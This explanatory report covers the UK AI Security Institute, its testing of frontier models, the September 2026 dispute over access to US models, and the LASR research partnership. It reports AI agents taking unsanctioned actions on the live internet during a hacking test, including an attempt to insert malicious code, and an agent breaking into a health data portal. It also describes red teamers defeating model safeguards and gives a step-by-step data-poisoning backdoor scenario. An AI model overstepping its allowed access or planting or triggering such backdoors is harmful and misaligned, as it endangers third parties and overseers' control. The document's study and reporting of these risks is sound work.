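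A more serious problem is that AISI was running out of difficult tasks. Its longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable with older models. Without that limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The estimates are decent evidence that progress was very fast up to early 2026, but they cannot show how much better the newest models are.

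### Unsanctioned actions in summer 2026

AISI's own tests caused a security incident that July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. The most serious attempts, including one to insert malicious code into a public software project, failed. AISI said it would tighten its controls on internet access and monitor tests as they ran.

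### Attempts to defeat safeguards

AISI also tests whether people can get a model to help with requests it should refuse. Its red team, which plays the attacker, includes specialists who try many approaches by hand and with software. With the New York Times present, they got one chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax at home after it first refused. They took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

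The team still gets past every model's safeguards, so the time and skill an attack requires are more useful measures than a simple pass or fail. If it takes specialists hours to do what once took them minutes, a casual user is much less likely to succeed. The government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that safeguards were improving but protection still varied between companies. Protection also varies by subject, so a model that is well protected against questions about biology may be easier to misuse for something else.

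Attackers are improving as well. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that could defeat even the best-defended systems. Safeguards that withstand current attacks may need retesting when new methods appear.

Most of these protections do not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot watch how people use a downloaded copy, ban a user or withdraw the model, and users can often train away its habit of refusing. When AISI tested leading open-weight models on hacking tasks in 2026, safeguards hardly got in its way, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

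### Criminal misuse and the Dstl partnership

The two arrangements that Kyle announced in Munich have produced rather different public records.

In July 2025, the AI Security Institute was still hiring a leader for its criminal misuse team and said the team would work with national security and serious crime experts in government. It planned to test models that generate images, video and audio, as well as consumer apps built on them, and to study anonymised records of how people use AI.

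In December 2025 AISI and Thorn, a child safety organisation, published a protocol advising AI developers, and the websites that host their models, on how to prevent models from producing child sexual abuse images and how to respond when they do. Testing for this is difficult because British law bans creating or possessing such images in all circumstances, so a company that tested its own model could commit a crime. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that new legislation would let the government authorise a small number of organisations to run these tests under strict conditions. AISI helped shape the legislation and was to design the conditions with the Home Office.

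Two months later, AISI published *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, in which Mai, Gausen and colleagues looked at romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. They asked models for help over a series of messages, as a real criminal might, and varied the criminal's skill from a person with no technical knowledge to an organised group. Law enforcement experts helped write the marking scheme, which measured whether an answer was ready to use and whether it gave the criminal more than a basic web search would.

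AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports the results of more than 20,000 tests on 14 models. Of the models' answers, 88.5% scored low on readiness for use and 67.5% scored low on the information they provided. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist insight, and nearly all of these came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. How much a model helped a fraudster depended on whether it had safeguards, and larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful.

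This is fairly reassuring about written help, but the study did not cover fake voices, images or video. That is a large omission for research on romance scams and impersonation, where a convincing voice could matter more than a well-written message. In February 2026 AISI announced a partnership with ElevenLabs to study the security of voice AI, which may start to fill the gap. It is also unclear how much of the fraud study was the criminal misuse team's work, because AISI's website lists it under societal resilience.

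Little is public about the partnership with Dstl. No title or summary in AISI's list of blog posts up to late October 2026 mentions Dstl. Some of AISI's biology work may still have come out of the partnership. The two may have done a lot of secret work together or very little.

### What the tests are for

Testing mainly benefits the security agencies by giving them time to prepare. The most capable models have so far been closed, meaning that their developers keep them on their own computers, and open-weight models have caught up later. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. When testers find a dangerous new skill in a closed model, the agencies can therefore estimate how long they have before criminals can use the same skill without safeguards.

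A full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. An attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts may not need a model that succeeds often.

AISI passes its findings on hacking to the NCSC to inform the NCSC's advice to businesses. For example, AISI's tests showed that Mythos Preview could exploit weak networks, which gave companies a good reason to install security updates and control access to their systems. The tests measure what someone could do with a model, so the agencies still need their own intelligence to find out whether anyone intends to do it.

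The tests also provide almost no information about the security of the company that built the model. Mythos Preview would have completed the same 22 steps however well Anthropic protected its weights. A high score means that theft of the weights would be more serious, but not that it is more or less likely to succeed.

In July 2026, AISI described how its control red team was testing the internal monitors of frontier AI companies as part of its research on models that might evade oversight.

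## Access to American models and the dispute of September 2026

AISI can test a model only if it has access to it, and American companies own most of the leading models. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model from the institute, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold others.

### Voluntary access

AISI has no legal right to see a model, so it depends on voluntary agreements with the main developers for access before release. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, for example when a hospital or bank adopts one. That approach does little to help AISI, whose most useful work happens before anyone uses a model.

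Companies had reasons to cooperate anyway. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, and few other bodies can do the same. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is smaller and was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing that spring, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get it. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a few organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

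The public seldom learns which models AISI has received. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Withholding this information protects commercial secrets but makes it hard for outsiders to notice when a company stops cooperating.

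In June the American government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, cutting off foreign users. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, says that officials acted after discovering a jailbreak. The restrictions applied even to foreign nationals working for American AI companies, and Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect Britain.

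### The exclusion from Mythos 5.1

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, only to approved members of Project Glasswing, a group it had formed after launching the original Mythos. Its announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

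About a week later the Financial Times revealed that AISI had not received the model. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. An unnamed British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, but the newspaper had no confirmation.

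AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the exclusion in a letter that month to the Commons Business and Trade Committee. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had written to him on 7 September without mentioning Mythos. In that letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he complained that MPs had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months, only for it to propose a date when they would be away.

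According to the institute's letter, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. De Zoete also wrote that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quoted him as writing that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". He did not claim that AISI saw every important model. An update such as Mythos 5.1 might not count as an industry-wide jump, although AISI had warned in May that a later version of a model could noticeably change its assessment.

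The Astra test shows that AISI had not lost access to American models in general. The Cabinet Office called Astra OpenAI's most powerful model, and AISI tested it around the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testers.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (CNA). The next day an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (via Business Standard).

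Nobody involved would discuss the request on the record. According to Stan, Politico got no comment from Anthropic, Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and the White House did not answer either outlet. Still, people in two governments gave matching accounts, so the request very probably happened. Its date, its wording and the exact models it covered are much less certain.

The date bears on the Mythos 5.1 decision. The senior American official told Politico that prior review "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy was already in place on 1 September and could explain why Anthropic left AISI out. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, but LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later stated as fact that the request had caused the exclusion. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии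 и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) dates the White House decision to late September and says Anthropic then restricted Mythos 5.1. That order cannot be right, because Anthropic had limited the model to American organisations on the day of its release.

The official's claim can be reconciled with AISI's test of Astra, because a policy of American review first would have let OpenAI share the model after that review.

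Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. AISI could still test a public version after launch, like any other customer, but it would have missed the chance to report flaws before release. It might also have lacked the unrestricted version that its testers ask for.

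The British government neither confirmed nor denied the request in its public statement. It said AISI "continues to work closely with the US government" and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials played down the effect on the institute.

The news was awkward for Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations in New York presenting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and proposing a leading international role for AISI. Trump, whom he met on 22 September, dismissed the idea of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Burnham also intended to make AI the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency, and he could hardly do that without American cooperation. Ministers therefore had good reason to avoid a public quarrel, though none has said this was why they kept quiet.

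### The reported reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind. American developers could now give AISI their models before release without getting into trouble with the White House, according to Reuters' account of the story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, who had become AI minister. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

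Narayan publicly confirmed the next day that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, and named one of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives talking.

In his speech, Narayan said that Britain had worked with the American government "to retain access". "Retain" suggests that AISI had never lost it. AISI had acknowledged losing access only to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss.

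Argon is also weak evidence that the White House had withdrawn its request. Google makes the model, and Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. At the start of October, Google was putting Argon through the American government's voluntary process for pre-release access and had given it to a group of trusted cyber defenders, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. American officials may therefore have seen Argon before AISI did, as the White House had wanted with other models.

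Better evidence came in early December, when AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model released two weeks earlier. The model had needed only 5 hours and 18 minutes to beat a cyber test that AISI expected to use for months. OpenAI confirmed that AISI had tested a version from before the release (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*), so early access was working again by November, at least for OpenAI. Anthropic's case is less clear. The Telegraph reported that the new arrangement included Anthropic's models, but Narayan did not name any of them, and the October coverage left open whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

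Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that access had returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, so it may not be how long the restriction lasted. The restriction lasted nearly six weeks if it is counted from the release of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's speech.

Neither government appears to have published the terms of the new arrangement. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable it was, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

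### Two explanations for the request

The senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This is plausible for models that are good at hacking, because they can find unknown flaws and give their first users a head start in fixing or exploiting them. Another reason for worry emerged the day before Politico's story appeared, when Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. If OpenAI shared Astra with AISI after an American review, Washington had only delayed British access.

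It is less clear why AISI had to wait at all, since American officials could have fixed their own systems while the British ran their tests. The explanation makes more sense if Washington feared that the model would leak, or that a foreign government would find flaws in American software and keep them secret. It might also have feared an accident during testing. AISI's agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking exercise that summer, though none of the officials quoted in the coverage mentioned this.

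Alternatively, Washington may have treated AISI like any other foreign government body. The official's explanation to Politico began "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had shared Mythos 5.1 with comparable American organisations, and the June restrictions had also depended on nationality. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that some people in Britain feared in September that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed frontier models. British officials told the Financial Times of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, which would make the motive partly commercial.

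The two explanations are compatible. American officials could have been worried about their own networks and still have used nationality to decide who had to wait, because it is a quick and simple rule. This seems the most likely account, since it would explain why they later accommodated an ally that complained. But the evidence about their motive consists of a few remarks by one unnamed official, and the Trump administration has refused to publish its AI security framework, which might have shown whether the rules treat allies differently.

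Whatever the motive, AISI now seems to need the US government's goodwill as well as the developer's. In September the White House only made a request, but the companies had seen in June that it was prepared to use export controls. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but such a law might not have helped much with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there.

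### Whether the security label affects access

The "security" label may have helped AISI gain access to American models because it suits American politics. After Vance's speech in Paris, an institute concerned with weapons and cyber attacks was easier to present in Washington as a useful ally than one concerned with safety. AISI's best period of access also came after the renaming, when it received Mythos Preview and other foreign governments did not. But AISI was already testing leading models under its old name. It was also better funded than the American institute, so Anthropic may have given it access for its expertise instead.

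The label could also count against AISI. A government that sees a model as a security asset has reason to be wary of giving it to another country's security institute, especially one that shares its hacking findings with part of an intelligence agency. A body known for studying accidents and bias might cause less concern, though it would probably have less to offer on hacking.

The Mythos 5.1 episode does not help to decide between these arguments. Canada, France, Japan and several other countries have institutes similar to AISI, and none of them could have had the model, because Anthropic had not shared it with anyone outside the United States. An institute that still had "safety" in its name would have been refused too. The reversal does not help either, because it reportedly resulted from lobbying and personal contacts. A better test would be a case in which Washington let a company share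 a model with one allied institute but not with another of similar skill and a different remit; no such case is on public record.

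## The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The British government also pays for AI security research outside AISI. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership of government departments, intelligence agencies, universities and companies. AISI is a partner but does not run it. LASR's researchers study how an adversary could attack an AI system or use one against Britain, and the laboratory helps small British firms develop defences to sell. Ministers announced LASR on 25 November 2024, nearly three months before AISI changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

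LASR Labs, a London programme that trains people in AI safety research, has almost the same name as LASR. People at LASR Labs have written about data poisoning, which LASR also studies, so a reader could easily mistake their work for the government laboratory's.

### The announcement at Lancaster House

Pat McFadden, a Cabinet Office minister with the title Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, announced LASR at the NATO Cyber Defence Conference in London. Most of his speech, *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech to the NATO Cyber Defence Conference*, was about Russia. He described Russian attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid and mobile networks, and said that groups aligned with Russia had claimed at least nine cyber attacks on NATO states.

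He presented AI as the next stage of the same contest. In 2023 the United States had for the first time publicly accused a state, North Korea, of using AI in its hacking. North Korea had tried to use AI to develop malicious software faster and to look for weaknesses in other countries' systems. McFadden expected other states to follow, and said Britain had to stay ahead in a "new AI arms race".

According to RUSI's *UK minister criticized over 'hyperbolic' speech on Russia's cyber capabilities* (2024), a former American counterintelligence analyst called the speech "ridiculous" and the head of RUSI's cyber research group called it "a step backwards". They objected to the minister's claims about Russia, not to the laboratory.

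The North Korean case is a good reason to study how adversaries use AI, but a weaker reason for most of the work LASR has made public, which concerns attacks on AI systems themselves. Jean Innes, the head of the Alan Turing Institute (one of LASR's partners), gave a better reason for that work a few weeks later. She said that businesses and public services would not get the benefits of AI unless someone protected it from interference and attack.

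At the launch, LASR's purpose was broader still. Reuters' *Britain, NATO must stay ahead in 'new AI arms race'* (2024) reported that it would help create better tools for cyber defence, and McFadden also said AI was valuable to intelligence agencies for collecting and analysing information. The Alan Turing Institute later described the mission in similarly broad terms, as reducing risks "to and from AI" (*The Alan Turing Institute's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*).

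### Money and partners

LASR began with £8.22 million from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security work across several departments. The government invited companies to contribute too. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* calls this a "catalytic funding model", meaning public money comes first in the hope of attracting private money.

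The Foreign Office leads the programme. In *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, a written answer to an MP, Doughty (2024) said that departments had developed the idea jointly and designed it to inform the work of each. The Foreign Secretary is also the minister responsible for GCHQ, which may be why the Foreign Office leads what looks like a science project.

*Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) lists the other government partners as GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, the science department DSIT and the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. Dstl and the institute were already partners in LASR when Kyle announced their separate partnership in Munich. LASR also planned to work with allied countries, starting with NATO members and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

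Other lists of the laboratory's partners differ. Oxford's includes GCHQ and the NCSC but leaves out Dstl and AISI. The Turing's names the Foreign Office and DSIT, then refers only to "intelligence agencies". These lists may just be shorter, but there does not seem to be a public account of what each government partner contributes.

McFadden said the laboratory would be "at the University of Oxford". That was misleading, because LASR has no single laboratory. When LASR (2024) quoted his speech in its own launch notice, it cut those words. Four organisations outside government, which LASR calls its delivery partners, started work in December 2024. Plexal's *LASR work commences* describes how they divided it:

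- Plexal, an innovation company in east London, deals with industry. It runs programmes for small firms and provides a shared workspace, the LASR Hub.
- The University of Oxford took on ten doctoral students across five science departments. Its Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre studies the supply chains behind AI systems and how well countries have prepared for attacks.
- The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, studies weaknesses in AI models, ways to detect interference with them, and safeguards against malicious use. It also brings in researchers from other universities.
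- Queen's University Belfast has a centre where academics and companies work on AI and cyber security together. Its researchers were already trying to stop attackers from disguising malicious software so that AI-based detectors miss it.

### A poisoned model, step by step

LASR's three main research areas are the security of AI agents, the computers and networks that AI runs on, and the AI supply chain (LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment*). The supply chain covers everything that goes into an AI system before the customer gets it, including training data, software and models trained by someone else. Most organisations cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, so they have to trust those components.

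Suppose a water company downloads a free model and adapts it to identify urgent fault reports from its engineers. Two years earlier, an attacker had published some ordinary-looking web pages in which an unusual phrase was followed by text that trains a model to behave in a particular way when given that phrase. The model's developer collected those pages along with billions of others and trained on them, and does not know that anything is wrong.

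This is data poisoning, and the hidden behaviour is a backdoor. The model handles normal reports well, so it passes the water company's tests. Later the attacker gets the phrase into a fault report, perhaps through a public complaints form. The model might then mark a serious fault as harmless. If it can also send messages, it might leak confidential data, a danger the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* mentions.

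*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) summarises a study in which AISI, Anthropic, the Turing and an Oxford research group found that 250 malicious documents could be enough to put a backdoor in a model, whatever its size. The finding challenged researchers' earlier assumption that a poisoning attack would need a certain percentage of the training data. For a large model, even a small percentage would be an impractical number of documents.

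The study included a model with 600 million parameters (another name for weights) and one with 13 billion, which had learned from more than 20 times as much data. An attack using 250 documents worked on both. If success depended on the documents' percentage of the training data, the larger model would have required more than 5,000. One person could write 250 web pages, but an attacker would also have to get them past whatever filters the developer uses. The finding may not hold for the largest frontier models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters.

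Small firms in LASR's company programmes offer defences that the water company could use. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups set to strengthen critical AI resilience* introduces three firms that Plexal chose in early 2026. Tikos Technologies traces which parts of a model become active as it works, to look for weaknesses before anyone relies on it. Secure Agentics monitors running AI agents and intervenes when one behaves in unintended ways. Mind Foundry, an Oxford spin-out, turns sensor data into advice for decision-makers, and its connection with poisoned models is less obvious. eCora, a firm from an earlier programme, seals software inside a secure container, which could limit what a compromised model can reach.

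LASR also asked firms for ways to check where AI components come from. With such a check, the water company could detect tampering after the model's release, because its copy would not match the developer's. The check would miss the backdoor in this example, because the developer accidentally trained that backdoor into the original model and the company has a genuine copy. Finding that kind of backdoor requires looking inside the model or watching what it does.

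It is hard to tell how well these products would work, because the descriptions come from the firms and from Plexal, whose job is to promote them, and Plexal's announcement includes no test results. A dormant backdoor is a difficult case for all of the products. A monitoring tool has little to detect until the trigger phrase appears, and by then it may be able to limit the damage but not prevent the first bad decision.

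### People, money and company programmes

LASR's first public results were mostly researchers it had funded. In *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, a May 2025 speech to CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference, McFadden (2025) said that LASR had funded the ten Oxford doctorates, a team of nine researchers at the Turing, and work at eight other universities, including Queen's University Belfast and Lancaster. He promised another £7 million "over the next financial year". The British financial year had started a month earlier, so he could have meant either 2025–26 or 2026–27.

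The two sums total about £15.2 million. No later funding appears to be public, so it is unclear whether LASR's budget has changed. No one has published how the partners divided the money.

LASR's programmes for companies are the best-documented part of its work. The first, LASR Validate, ran for six weeks from early 2025. It helped six small firms learn what banks, telephone companies and the defence sector needed, and propose a first version of a product (Plexal's *LASR Validate begins*). Some of the firms worked directly on defending against attacks. Syncrosis, for instance, had a system for catching poisoned queries and prompt injections. Others' work was less directly related to security. Fuzzy Labs helps companies put AI models into use, and Pytilia reduces the number of false alarms that analysts have to check.

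The second programme came out of a partnership with Cisco, the American network equipment maker. McFadden had announced at CYBERUK that Cisco would be LASR's first technology partner and would work with GCHQ and the NCSC. Plexal and Cisco ran the ten-week programme, on the security of AI agents, from August to October 2025. Agents that work together need a reliable way to verify each other's identity. Cisco offered participants funding, mentoring, a secure place to test their products and a desk at the LASR Hub (Cisco, 2025).

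Cisco and the government also sponsored the search for supply-chain firms that began in December 2025. In 2026, LASR's website listed further calls in all three of its research areas, the last with a July deadline (LASR).

Cisco was also supposed to build a demonstrator in the north-west of England to show how scientists and businesses could manage the risks of AI. In June 2026, more than a year after McFadden's speech, LASR still described the demonstrator projects as future work. Nobody seems to have announced that one had opened, though they may have started without publicity.

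Cisco's involvement shows that LASR attracted at least one large company, but this does not establish that the catalytic model worked, because neither Cisco nor the government has said how much Cisco contributed. Little is public about the small firms either. Plexal did not disclose the size of any grant or name a customer when it announced the first and third groups, so an outsider cannot tell whether a bank or a power company is better protected as a result.

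### Research that nobody can trace

LASR's academic results are much harder to find than its company programmes. In March 2026 its research page described the three areas but listed no papers. Two months later its home page still had placeholder text instead of details of doctoral places (LASR). This is only weak evidence about the research itself, since academics usually publish through journals, conferences and their own universities. But LASR has given the public no convenient way to find out what its money paid for.

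The poisoning study illustrates the difficulty. Its subject is one LASR says it works on, and three of the organisations involved, the Turing, Oxford and AISI, belong or have belonged to the partnership. The nine researchers LASR funds at the Turing might well have taken part. However, neither Davies and Gal's summary nor AISI's announcement credits LASR, and the three organisations also do plenty of research without it. The full paper, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, should not count as a LASR success on this evidence.

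The gap is partly due to timing, because a doctorate at Oxford normally takes three or four years. Students who started in 2025 would not have finished by the end of 2026, although they could have published papers by then.

Secrecy probably explains more of it. In a second written answer in December 2024, Doughty said that "most of LASR's work will be classified". If so, outsiders can see only the smaller, and perhaps less important, part of the work. The public record is consistent with LASR having produced valuable methods that GCHQ is already using, or very little.

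Classification also makes LASR's commercial aims harder to achieve. A small firm can sell a defence to a water company only if it can explain what the defence does, and doctoral students need to publish to build a career. LASR presumably keeps its sensitive research away from the students and start-ups, but it has not explained how it decides which research is sensitive.

### LASR and AISI

The day after the launch, *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (2024), a trade press report, said that the AI Safety Institute seemed to "cover a lot of the same ground as LASR". This was fair given what was known then, because McFadden had said that the laboratory would assess AI's impact on national security, and AISI's tests for hacking and weapons also did that.

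The government did not really deny the overlap. When a member of the House of Lords asked what LASR could offer the public and private sectors, the science minister mostly described how AISI worked with LASR and the NCSC. Vallance (2025) said they were "coordinating where there are shared objectives", but did not say what those objectives were or who would lead on them.

In its later work, AISI mainly tests what a person could do with a frontier model, or what the model might do by itself. Most of LASR's later public work is about protecting the systems of organisations that use AI, such as banks and power companies, from attack. The table compares the two bodies' public work.

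| Subject | AISI | LASR |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tests models | No public work |
| Use of AI for hacking | Tests models | Within its mission, but few details are public |
| Model safeguards | Tries to defeat them | Research at the Turing |
| Poisoned data and compromised components | Research on poisoning | Research and company programmes on both |
| Loss of control | Research on control and alignment | Supports a firm that monitors agents |
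| Effects on jobs, markets and beliefs | Research | No public work |
| Help for small security firms | Outside its remit | A central aim |

AISI and LASR overlap most clearly in research on poisoning and AI agents, though even there they usually work at different stages. AISI's control team looks for general methods, while LASR helps firms like Secure Agentics sell a monitoring product to companies that already use agents. The poisoning study also suggests that the researchers cooperate, since Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote the summary of it for the Oxford group.

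LASR and AISI overlap less than their names suggest. LASR's name and most of its public work match DSIT's 2023 definition of "AI security", which covered only the protection of AI systems themselves. Three months after LASR's launch, AISI adopted the word "security" to cover a much wider range of dangers. Someone who knew only the names would probably expect AISI to be the body that protects AI systems.

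AISI employs its own researchers, who come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express, whereas LASR mostly pays for people who work elsewhere. The £7 million that McFadden promised LASR for a year is about a tenth of AISI's annual funding in 2026. AISI's Alignment Project, a group of funders supporting research on keeping AI systems to their operators' goals, could give out up to £27 million, according to Parallel Parliament. That is more than all the money announced for LASR.

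This comparison covers only public information, and classified work could change it. Both bodies are interested in how adversaries use AI for hacking, and both work with GCHQ and the NCSC, so they might be duplicating each other's classified research or dividing it sensibly.

LASR may also be building the kind of tools that AISI only measures. In December 2024 an MP asked how private investment would help LASR develop "autonomous cyber tooling", software that could find, exploit or repair weaknesses without a person directing each step. Doughty replied that the laboratory was at an early stage and gave protecting critical infrastructure as an example of work it might do. He did not say whether it would develop such tools.

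## Ties with the NCSC, GCHQ and the centre of government

AISI's best-documented tie to the intelligence agencies is its work with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, on hacking. Whatever AISI does with the rest of GCHQ is mostly secret. Outsiders have to guess from who runs AISI, which part of government it belongs to and who pays for it, which are all weaker evidence than a joint project.

Ministers have tended to promise cooperation in general terms. When the UK government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said AISI would work alongside the national security community and build on the NCSC's expertise. It did not describe a particular project, and neither did Kanishka Narayan when he told an MP a year later that the institute "works with the national security community", as Parallel Parliament records.

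### Directors and staff

GCHQ's director joined the advisory board of AISI's predecessor in 2023, long before AISI changed its name. A much closer link came in September 2025, when Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director. AISI confirmed his appointment the following month, after a journalist asked about it, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, describes work on understanding AI threats and speeding up the responsible use of AI, as well as crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents.

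In *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, Hersey (2025) interpreted the appointment as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. Transformer expected it to strengthen AISI's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Stronger partnerships seem likely, but AISI's published work under Beaumont does not show a move away from safety. AISI continued to research models that might evade their overseers. By June 2026, its Alignment Project had also awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams, according to *Director AISI*, the institute's advertisement for Beaumont's permanent successor.

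Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). GCHQ therefore has a senior official who has run AISI, which probably makes it easier for the two organisations to work together. There does not seem to be a public account of anything they did together during his eleven months in charge.

The new director, Henry de Zoete, came from politics and business. His official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, lists no intelligence post. He advised the Prime Minister on AI in 2023 and 2024, when he helped set up the institute, and returned to government in March 2026 as an adviser in DSIT. He co-founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy suppliers and has invested in more than a hundred start-ups. The chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, is a civil servant who joined when AISI was still a taskforce and later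 led its research and evaluation teams (*Nate Burnikell*).

The director's job description is a better guide to AISI's ties with the agencies than the director's background. Judged by background alone, Beaumont's appointment would suggest a move towards the agencies and de Zoete's a move away. The job advertisement made the director and the chief research officer equal co-leaders, with the research officer in charge of science and the director in charge of policy, national security and operations. The director would lead AISI's dealings with the national security community and handle "highly sensitive issues", sometimes at short notice. Any director would therefore have regular contact with the agencies. The post was still in the civil service, and was open to people from Ireland, the Commonwealth and much of Europe who had the right to work in Britain and passed the security checks.

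Some less senior staff also have national security backgrounds. The AI Security Institute's *About* mentions people with experience of the national security community in its policy, operations and strategy teams, along with others from Downing Street, start-ups and large companies. It gives no numbers, so it is unclear how many are former intelligence officers.

Jade Leung was AISI's most direct link to Downing Street. From August 2025 she split her time between her job as AISI's chief technology officer and a new post as the Prime Minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI Adviser*, 2025). On 23 September 2026 the government announced that she would leave both full-time roles at the end of the month for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair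 of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she would become AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the new unit running the government's overall AI strategy. She would also take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

The announcement described the "security adviser" role as a continuing one in strategic advice on AI safety and security. It mentioned no work with any agency, though the title might suggest a closer tie to them. Her departure as the Prime Minister's adviser probably weakened AISI's connection with Downing Street slightly, because none of AISI's executives now held that post. The government said it would appoint a replacement later.

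### Inside the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as Prime Minister in July 2026, according to Raconteur, and divided its work among other departments. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. Its exact place there is less clear, because Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC), which combined Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that most directly serve the Prime Minister and his ministers.

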